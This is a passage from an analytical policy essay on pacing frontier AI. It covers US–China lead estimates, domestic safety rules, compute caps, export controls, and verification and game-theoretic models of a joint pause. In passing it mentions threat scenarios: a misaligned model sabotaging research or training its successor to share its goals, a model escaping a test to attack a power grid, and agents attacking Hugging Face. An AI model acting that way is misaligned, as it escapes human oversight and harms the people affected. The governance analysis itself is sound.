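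The clearest lesson is that the prospect of inspections influenced Soviet leaders more than American restraint or a promise that nobody could check. The Soviet Union signed the Convention months after approving the expansion, and American restraint did not make it comply. In November 1986, after 17 years of that restraint, the Soviet leadership discussed destroying its biological stockpiles because it expected a planned treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors to its sites. Officials delayed the work until about 1989 and meant to keep the research programme.

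## Slowing down at home without losing the lead

Nixon gave up weapons that the United States could easily do without. Slowing frontier AI would be a bigger sacrifice, but defenders of a slowdown usually reply that America is ahead, so it can give up part of its lead for safety and still finish first. Whether it can depends on how much each safety measure would shorten the lead, and on whether the government could speed development up again in time.

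### What safety rules cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten in 2025, Scott Alexander estimated how much safety laws would add to the cost of training AI. The laws then under debate, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, would mainly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. Alexander guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run such tests, had annual budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do similar work, which is about 0.1% of a training cost of $25 billion or more for GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would raise the true figure about tenfold, to 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected to be the next demands.

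Alexander estimated that America had ten times as much compute as China. If safety rules make training 2% more expensive, an American company can train a model 9.8 times as big as China's best instead of ten times as big. Compute doubles every nine months, so growth makes up a 2% loss in about eight days.

For the laws it covers, the estimate looks reasonable, and even a large error wouldn't change the conclusion. But it measures the burden mostly in money, while the lead is measured in time. If a rule made a developer wait a month to use each new model while inspectors tested it, the tests might cost very little and still use up an eighth to a quarter of a four-to-eight-month lead. The lead is also shorter than the compute ratio suggests. Alexander thought a tenfold compute advantage was worth one to two years, but most measurements of the Chinese lag are well below that.

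The demands have also grown. Some 2026 proposals are meant to slow development, so a figure of 1% or 2% no longer describes them. Alexander foresaw this and accepted that competition with China would become a relevant objection if the rules became much stricter and China solved its chip shortage.

Alexander was more worried about rules for the organisations that use AI. Colorado's AI law of 2024 required schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions to check every year whether their systems discriminate. Such a law adds almost nothing to the cost of training a model, but it could discourage many small organisations from using one. Alexander thinks China hopes to win by putting slightly weaker models to work in factories, robots and drones. If so, a country could keep its lead in models and still fall behind because of rules that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

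### Whether speed buys security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He rejects the three assumptions he says the idea depends on: that extra speed produces a durable lead, that safety rules seriously hold back innovation, and that racing without them makes the country more secure.

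His evidence against a durable lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Percentages like these are a poor measure of the lead. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025. So the American lead has lasted, even though individual advances soon spread.

Gan's model gives a better test of how much extra speed would help. In his main calibration, diffusion closes 10.6% of the capability gap every month. If both countries' own research otherwise stayed steady, half of the extra lead from a short burst of speed would disappear in about six and a half months, which supports Abiri. A leader who slowed down briefly and then returned to full speed would also regain half of the lost ground in that time. This is a good reason to think that the United States can give up some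 of its lead. Neither result is reliable once AI systems do much of the research, because a small early gain might then compound.

Abiri answers the second assumption by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. The claim about investment fits AI badly, since lightly regulated America received 75% of the world's AI venture capital in 2025 and the European Union 6%. How much a rule slows innovation also depends on whom it covers. The studies of Europe's data protection law found large losses among small companies, but the biggest frontier developers signed the European code of practice and stayed in the market, which fits his argument better.

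On security, Abiri argues that deregulation exposes societies to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation now, to bioweapons that are easier to make later, and eventually to AI that nobody can control. He rejects the view that developing AI a month faster is always worth more than any reduction in risk. That view is extreme, and rejecting it doesn't settle how many months of delay a particular precaution is worth.

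### Caps, waits, safety cases and building limits

In the summer of 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed several ways for the American government to slow frontier development. One is to cap the compute that companies use to make better models. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for research on capabilities. Auditors working inside the companies would check that they complied.

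A company might pass off capability research as safety research. To discourage this, the group would make it publish the code and results of its safety work, so competitors would share any gain. The safety share would start at about 5% and rise once the auditors were satisfied. Another loophole is to have outsiders produce training data with the company's models, so companies would have to promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' conversations.

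A waiting period restricts what a new model may do, without limiting compute. In the group's version, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. Amodei's version lasts 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that if it started in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both figures are medians of wide distributions.

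If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would cut a six-month lead to between 1 and 2.5 months. The loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers would also have to wait longer to copy new American models. The delay sets back progress most when AI is greatly speeding up research, so people who doubt this will happen should expect the rule to have little effect on the lead. The delay also postpones when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. But auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. In Gan's model, a long delay also raises total risk when a follower is racing.

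A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to build or use. The AI Futures Project proposes that independent assessors with the same access as employees estimate the risk each company will run over the coming months, and that the government set a limit. The project's example of a limit is an average of roughly 1% existential risk per company per month. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

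Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months and 60% after 30. A monthly limit therefore allows more total risk the longer the dangerous period lasts, and the government would have to tighten it if development slowed.

Safety cases are attractive because they respond to what goes wrong. If a company caught its model trying to corrupt the next one, it would need to withdraw the model or fix the problem, while a compute cap would let it carry on slowly. But nobody can yet measure such risks precisely. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use the judgement calls to punish a company it disliked. In its summer proposals, the group thought safety cases would be the best system if run well. By December, Lifland was citing a newer post by the group whose title calls them the wrong way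 to pace "right now", and saw more promise in compute caps.

Limits on data centres are easier to check than any of these, because anyone can see whether a building is there. But they take compute away from safety research and customers as well as from capability research, and the company decides what to cut. They are also slow to undo. A government could lift a waiting period in a day, but a data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build, and a lead of four to eight months could be gone by then.

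### The case for going first

That difference in reversibility matters because the AI Futures Project's case for acting alone assumes that the United States can speed up again if China is about to overtake. The group thinks about a year of catch-up time is enough for American companies to reduce the risk substantially. China might also follow the American example, since it too wants AI development to be safe. Even if it doesn't, the auditors and officials will have gained practice that would help if an agreement became possible later.

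The group's most surprising argument is that slowing down could increase America's lead. American companies can't yet protect their models against spies from a determined state, so if one raced to superhuman AI, China might obtain the same system soon afterwards. If the company slowed down and used the time to improve security, China could steal less when the most dangerous models arrived.

The weak point is the plan to speed up before the lead is lost. Estimates of how far China lags already differ by several months, even though Chinese companies publish their models. If Beijing moved its best work into secret projects, American officials might learn too late that the lead had gone. To allow for that risk, they would have to use only part of the lead for slowing down.

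The group's members also disagree about when to begin. All of them want strict limits once AI can fully automate software engineering, which their median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Some think strict limits would clearly be good already, while others expect little or no net benefit. They agree on starting with trials, especially of a rule that 5% to 20% of compute goes to safety research.

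### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei's essays of September and November 2026 turned domestic pacing from a proposal by outsiders into the policy of a leading company. In the first, Amodei explains that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it was helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

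He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

A slowdown of a year or two is longer than the lead allows. Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China, which is a matter of months. Even the more generous measure, a catch-up time of about a year, only reaches the bottom of his one-to-two-year range. So he needs either a longer lead or Chinese cooperation. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked for both in the same essay, saying that Washington should sell China no powerful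 AI chips or chip-making equipment and should crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres.

In November Amodei set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and limits on how fast frontier AI advances. The government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei claims that America is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back. Amodei supports three bills for that purpose, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

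Lifland thinks the plan is far too weak. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and says little about international coordination in the November essay, so Lifland infers that he expects domestic action to be nearly enough. The AI Futures Project believes that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate hard with China, and to resume only if the talks fail and China is determined to race. Amodei did list global coordination as one of his three steps, so the two sides disagree less about whether an agreement is desirable than about how dangerous it would be to go on without one. The underlying disagreement is about how hard alignment is. A longer American lead might be sufficient if alignment takes one or two years of careful work, but no domestic policy can provide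 enough time if it takes ten.

Critics on the other side think that even Amodei's version concedes too much. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that the plan would delay superintelligence and also discourage American open-weight models, since a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded. He notes that people downloaded the Chinese Qwen models three billion times in six months. The plan does conflict with releasing open weights at the frontier. But most of those downloads are weak evidence of who has the strongest models, and an American company could still publish weaker ones if the law applied only to the frontier. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of his proposals outside Anthropic as "chilly".

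### Buying time with export controls and security

If the lead is too short, the United States could try to lengthen it. Gan calculates how much longer the leader could pause if it slowed the follower. In his model, chip controls reduce the follower's own research, and better security reduces diffusion. The table assumes that the leader spends its pause on safety research and that all danger ends when one country finishes.

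| Change to the follower | Catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause | Chance with the longest pause that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% | 29% |
| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 months | 28% | 24% |
| Own research a quarter slower | 13.5 months | 28% | 24% |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 25% | 18% |

Halving diffusion helps most, but it is also a very large change. In the simple version of the model, small changes of equal size have the same effect. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, cutting either diffusion or the follower's own research by 10% adds about 0.6 months. The table therefore doesn't prove that security is a better investment than chip controls, and Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost or whether it could be done.

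Rhodium Group's estimates imply that strictly enforcing chip controls would halve the compute available to Chinese developers in 2027. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so halving compute would slow China's own research by 29%, slightly more than the 25% in the table. That would add roughly two months to the catch-up time. The gain would be larger if the controls had already widened the gap before the pause began.

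Two months is useful but modest, which is hard to reconcile with the importance Anthropic gives to chips. Chhabra (2025), presenting the company's position in Senate testimony, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. If most Chinese progress comes from American research, as Gan's calibration assumes, copying and theft deserve at least as much attention as chips. Chips would matter more if Chinese developers relied less on copying.

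Selling China more chips could shrink America's lead much more than safety rules would. Astral Codex Ten cites Institute for Progress projections of the compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China with no smuggling, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if America also allowed sales of advanced chips. Alexander complains that some officials who oppose safety rules because of the race have also worked to loosen the chip controls.

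Some safety policies can also help a country keep its lead. SB 53 makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased model weights, and such protections matter as much for stopping spies as for preventing an AI from escaping. Chips that report their location would help inspectors verify a future pause and would also be harder to smuggle.

### Whether the controls provoke China

Beijing condemned the September essay instead of taking it as an offer of cooperation. Its commerce ministry did so within two days, Stan reports, and People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an expert who called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". The accusation of commercial interest is easy to make because Anthropic gains when Chinese competitors are short of chips.

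Hostile articles do little damage by themselves. A more serious possibility is that controls make China work harder. Alexander considers the argument that chip self-sufficiency is now something like China's fifth priority, and that a large American lead would make it the first. He thinks keeping the lead small now to make it bigger later is too convoluted. He adds that people who want a small lead to keep China calm can't also oppose safety rules because they shrink the lead.

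Some opponents of regulation are inconsistent, but pointing this out doesn't rebut Bauschard's warning that Beijing might act before an American advantage became permanent. Controls that lengthen the lead make such action more likely if China expects America to use the extra months to reach superintelligence first. They are less threatening if America visibly uses the time for safety, but Washington can't count on Beijing to believe in a pause it can't verify.

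Chip controls and talks have coexisted so far. In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, and Bessent announced a dialogue on superintelligence. This is too little evidence that China would accept limits on its own AI while America withholds chips. Guarding model weights is a less provocative way to gain time than withholding chips, because China can't openly claim a right to a company's weights. Companies can still share their safety research, and the AI Futures Project's compute rules would require them to publish it.

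### Whether angry voters would choose these measures

Few of the people who voted against data centres were asking for a waiting period. The opponents Gallup surveyed talked mostly about water, energy and local life, and a rule about which models may help with AI research would not lower electricity bills. A company that had to spend 70% of its compute on customers would keep its existing data centres just as busy. Annenberg found that 68% of Americans thought the government did too little to regulate AI, so many voters might support frontier rules if Congress proposed them. But this finding doesn't show whether they would accept such rules in place of a ban on building nearby.

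Voters can also act only through the governments they elect, and each level has different powers. A county can refuse a building permit, but it can't practically check how a company in California uses its chips. Compute caps and waiting periods need a state or federal government with expert auditors. Local anger therefore tends to lead to refused permits, the measure that is hardest to reverse and does the least for safety research.

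Congress may get the chance to write such rules in 2027, after Democrats take control of both houses in January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). It will have to decide whether a federal law should override state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, argues that it must, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Amodei wants a federal minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Either kind of law could leave local decisions about land and water untouched. If Congress slowed frontier research while towns kept rejecting data centres, both delays would shrink the US lead, and Congress could quickly reverse only the delay it had caused.

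## A slowdown agreed between governments

If the United States and China slow down together, neither gains on the other, and Chinese developers don't take over work that American developers give up. A joint pause can also last longer than a unilateral one. In Gan's model, the follower takes 12 months to catch a leader that pauses alone, but if both countries stop, the gap between them stays the same for as long as they comply.

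Nearly all of the benefit of a joint pause comes from the extra time. A 12-month joint pause with safety research leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, hardly lower than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. A 24-month joint pause leaves a 7% chance, and a 36-month pause leaves 2.3%. These figures assume that all danger ends when one country finishes. If each country's AI stays dangerous until that country itself finishes, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

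*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an agreement into rules, an institution to apply them, and technical means of checking and enforcing compliance. Both governments must also prefer the agreement to racing, and that preference may be harder to secure than inspections.

### Plan A and the draft treaty

Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments make a deal in 2029 and let AI advance under a shared ceiling on capability. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040.

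Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through sales records and electricity use. They would then move nearly all of the chips to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

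Companies would also publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, argues that openness would improve safety research and make cheating easier to spot. The authors think Plan A or something like it has a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

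Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They don't expect researchers to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence.

| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Delay superintelligence until about 2040 | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe, perhaps for decades |
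| Training | Shared ceiling that rises, then a pause | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, monitoring from 10²² |
| Chips | Nearly all in data centres that the rival can audit | No group larger than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites |
| Research | Continues in the open | Ban on work that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification |
| If a country breaks the deal | Destruction of computing capacity built since the deal | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |

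The treaty's limit on training is low. At 10²⁴ operations, it is a tenth of the amount at which European law presumes systemic risk, and about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took. The limit on chips, sixteen H100s, is low too. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at 40% of their top speed they would need about five years to reach the training limit.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead, forgo some useful AI and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, but they think racing is worse. Plan A gives up less, but it allows both countries to build AI as capable as top human experts before anyone has solved alignment. It would rely on secure data centres and constant monitoring to contain these systems. The choice between the two plans therefore depends largely on whether people could control AI at that level.

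### Why chips are easier to count than algorithms

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats compute as one of the most promising things to verify, because chips are physical objects and frontier developers need thousands of them. Algorithms are harder to verify because one can fit in a short document or in a researcher's memory.

Limits on compute become less effective if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would be as capable as one trained with 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start, and 16 chips could do training that would once have needed nearly 3,900. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, which by one estimate cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

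A chip shortage also encourages people to look for such savings. The China analyst Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese companies had turned to more efficient designs because they lacked compute. One such design activates only part of a model for each fragment of text. A treaty that capped training compute would give researchers everywhere the same incentive.

This is why the draft treaty restricts research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that would scan the use of AI models for signs of banned research. But the software works only on chips that inspectors monitor, and running an existing model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost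 all the relevant chips to be confident of detecting banned research.

### What inspectors can check now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspectors' visits to data centres as deployable today. It compares them with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections with cameras, satellite images and accounting of nuclear material. The visits take a lot of labour, though, and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding level of checking, which includes short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample chips, isn't yet feasible.

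Some verification methods would be less intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections as relatively established, while audits of the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers are still novel. Governments could first use these methods to enforce export controls, then apply what they learn to a treaty.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. One approach is for inspectors to limit how fast each rack of chips can send data, because training requires groups of chips to exchange large updates, while answers to customers are mostly short texts. At a limit of 10 megabytes a second, a full update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take 28 hours to leave the rack, but ordinary answers would get through. A cheat could compress the updates or send them less often, so the limit would slow training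 but not prevent it.

Inspectors could also record the data entering and leaving the racks and rerun a random sample of jobs to see whether the results match. If they checked one job in a thousand, someone who hid 5,000 forbidden jobs among the permitted ones would have less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a recording device that both sides could trust. The device is still a schematic design, and it can't help inspectors find undeclared data centres.

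Alexander expects the equipment for Plan A to take one or two years to prepare. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and equipping each new data centre would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to its price. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) also finds workable ways to verify some agreements, and argues that research now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk. Harack is more pessimistic about detailed rules for AI inside weapons, because few governments would let a rival examine such systems.

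### Why each country is tempted to cheat

Gan studies whether two countries would join a pause voluntarily and then keep to it. Each government chooses between pausing and advancing, and the value of the result depends on both choices.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 for each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 for each |

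These values combine survival, control over the future and costs. Gan sets the value of survival at 1 and the value of control at 4, which the countries split equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Gan then subtracts a cost of 0.2 for pausing or 0.8 for advancing. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, while a country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

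Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. It gets a payoff of 3.2 instead of 2.5 if its rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if its rival advances. So both advance and get 1.0, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Monitoring changes the calculation because a country that detects cheating can restart its own programme. The cheat then gets only the racing payoff of 1.0. If *p* is the chance of detection in time, cheating doesn't pay as long as

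2.5 ≥ *p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2,

which requires *p* to be at least 32%. The threat to restart is credible because racing, at 1.0, is better for the victim than waiting, at 0.6.

In this example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of going undetected. People who think one secret project could lead to human extinction would want a much higher chance of detection, and would have to pay for it.

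### How the time to respond runs out

The victim must discover the cheating before it is too late to respond. If inspectors make an average of *m* findings per month and the victim has *w* months to respond, the chance of finding the cheating in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32%, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*.

Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, where *m* is the number of findings a month. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the country being cheated has at least 6.9 months to respond.

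The time the follower needs to catch up shrinks a lot during the pause, even if nobody cheats. Both countries' AI stays at the same level, but they keep adding chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so after two years a secret project has 16 times as much and does research four times as fast.

| Months into the pause | Months to respond | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperation after monitoring |
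|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The time to respond falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth, so the countries would rather race. If monitoring costs half as much, they can cooperate until month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the scheduled restart comes before a country that cheated could catch up. The countries never reach an agreement if monitoring costs twice as much.

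If the victim needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If the countries agree to match each other's safety research, and inspectors verify it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, so an agreement could begin only if monitoring became cheaper. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain while China is short of chips and dependent on American research.

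The dates depend on the payoffs, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. If Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the model of AI development, a race at the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A government that feared racing that much would not resume it even after catching a rival cheating, so its threat to do so would deter nobody. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after about six months, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

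The example also assumes that a country gains something important from even a temporary lead. The follower's lead wouldn't last, because the original leader still finishes first in Gan's model. If Arbel and Tokson are right that temporary leads matter little, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

Plan A's pause lasts five years, far longer than 18.9 months. The plan is meant to keep growth in compute from undermining the deal by making that growth reversible. If the deal collapsed, the United States and China would destroy the data centres built since it began. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two ways to guarantee this. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Or each could put its new data centres where the other could destroy them without starting a world war, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones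 in Canada.

This would slow the loss of response time if it worked. But in the same scenario, AI does most paid work by the mid-2030s. A switch that disables a country's data centres would by then also disable much of its economy, and few governments would willingly give an adversary that power.

### When countries would pause without inspectors

The game in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has no inspectors. Each of two countries either pauses, which makes its AI safe, or races, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their best choices depend on how far apart they are, how much the winner gains, how bad a loss of control would be, and how certain they are about what it takes to build superintelligence. Four situations can result:

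- If a loss of control would be terrible enough, both countries pause whatever the other does.
- If they fear it less than they fear losing, both race. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so.
- If the leader fears catastrophe more than the follower does, or has less to gain by racing, the leader may pause while the follower races.

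People who make the leakage argument expect the last case, but the other cases show that it isn't inevitable. Pausing becomes more attractive when the winner's advantage is small, because there is less to gain from racing, and when success is uncertain, because a country that cuts corners may still not win.

In Gan's example, the winner gains control of the future, which is worth 4, four times as much as survival. If control were worth 2, cooperating and cheating would both be worth 1.6, and the temptation to cheat would disappear. If it were worth 1, each country would do better by pausing whatever its rival did. Gan's game therefore needs inspectors largely because Gan assumes that governments value control so highly.

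The moratorium model argues that the conditions for a pause are limited today but improving, and cites polls and expert statements that suggest growing fear of losing control. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The evidence is also mostly about Western publics and scientists, who don't make the decision in Beijing or Washington.

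### Secret projects and third countries

Under Plan A, a country that cheated as much as it could might hide 1.5% of its chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The result is similar in Gan's model. A leader at full speed uses half its compute for capability research, so a hidden project that used all its compute for this would have 3% as much research compute as the leader. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the project would run at about 17% of the leader's speed. Without new chips, it would take about 15 years to go from automating engineering to surpassing every human scientist.

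Better algorithms could shorten that time considerably. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, the hidden 1.5% of the country's chips could do as much after four years as all of its chips could at the start. Plan A would help cheaters because both countries would publish their research. But a pause would slow the discovery of new algorithms, since researchers need large amounts of compute to test them.

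An agreement must eventually include other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would give China about six months to catch up, and that a pause by both would probably give the next country a couple of years to do so. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI for permitted uses, and threatening those that refuse to join with sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could take stronger measures to disrupt the project. Those measures could start a war, so the treaty would be safest if the offer and the chip controls made them unnecessary.

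Alexander thinks the supply of chips gives the United States and China enough influence, because the companies and factories that make advanced chips are all in those two countries or in countries that depend on them. But the most important factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, so the two governments would have to manage the chip supply together in the place they are most likely to fight over.

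### What earlier agreements suggest

Rivals have verified limits on dangerous technology before. The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces under the START treaty, which was signed in 1991 and took effect in 1994. Russia suspended its participation in the successor treaty, New START, in 2023, and that treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was in force for little more than two years before President Trump withdrew. Alexander concludes that any AI deal should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted much longer, but without inspections it failed to stop the Soviet biological weapons programme.

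American officials assessing START in 1989 distinguished between detecting a violation, judging its importance and responding in time. Gan's game depends on the same three steps. The game leaves out one common reason for refusing inspections, which is that the same information can reassure a rival and help it plan an attack. An inspector who learns how an AI data centre works might also learn how to steal a model from it.

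Kokotajlo argues that an AI agreement has an advantage over nuclear arms control, because a misaligned AI could turn on its developer first, whereas a nuclear arsenal seldom endangers the country that owns it. He compares Plan A to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which officials who distrusted each other coordinated constantly. But that alliance had a common enemy already at war with both countries, while the danger from AI is still in dispute.

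### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China has rejected a slowdown on Amodei's terms but agreed to talk to the American government. Stan writes that Beijing treated the plan in Amodei's September essay like "a Cold War script". China's commerce ministry took the plan as evidence that the United States wants "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while also wanting restrictions to slow it down. Amodei did ask for both, so the objection is hard to dismiss as propaganda.

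Official contacts between the United States and China grew during 2026. When Trump and President Xi Jinping met in May, the American trade representative said that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion", according to Fudan University. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Xi then visited the White House and called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

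The visit produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both official statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue's purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Two days later, China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). On November 11, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent had announced the dialogue's launch.

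The two governments even use different terms. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement refers to an "AI Dialogue". The difference may only reflect Trump's dislike of the word "artificial", but a treaty to limit superintelligence would need one definition that inspectors in both countries could apply.

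The incident channel resembles the emergency line between Washington and Moscow. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before Beijing mistook the break-in for a deliberate attack. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Neither step slows AI development or gives anyone the right to inspect a data centre.

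To build on these contacts, Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions in stages. In unofficial meetings, Chinese and American experts have already discussed such measures, as well as terminology and the loss of control over AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from AI company employees, asks for international work on the tools for a slowdown. Governments could develop these tools before deciding whether to use them.

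Any limits would also require a bargain over relative power. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Alexander expects China to accept a tie because it is losing the race, but Friedman argues that a tie would be a loss for the United States. Washington would accept one only if it feared an uncontrolled race more than it valued its lead.

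The United States could offer chips instead of algorithms, but China might not value them much. In May, Trump said that China had chosen not to approve purchases of Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own".

### Whether the backlash helps American negotiators

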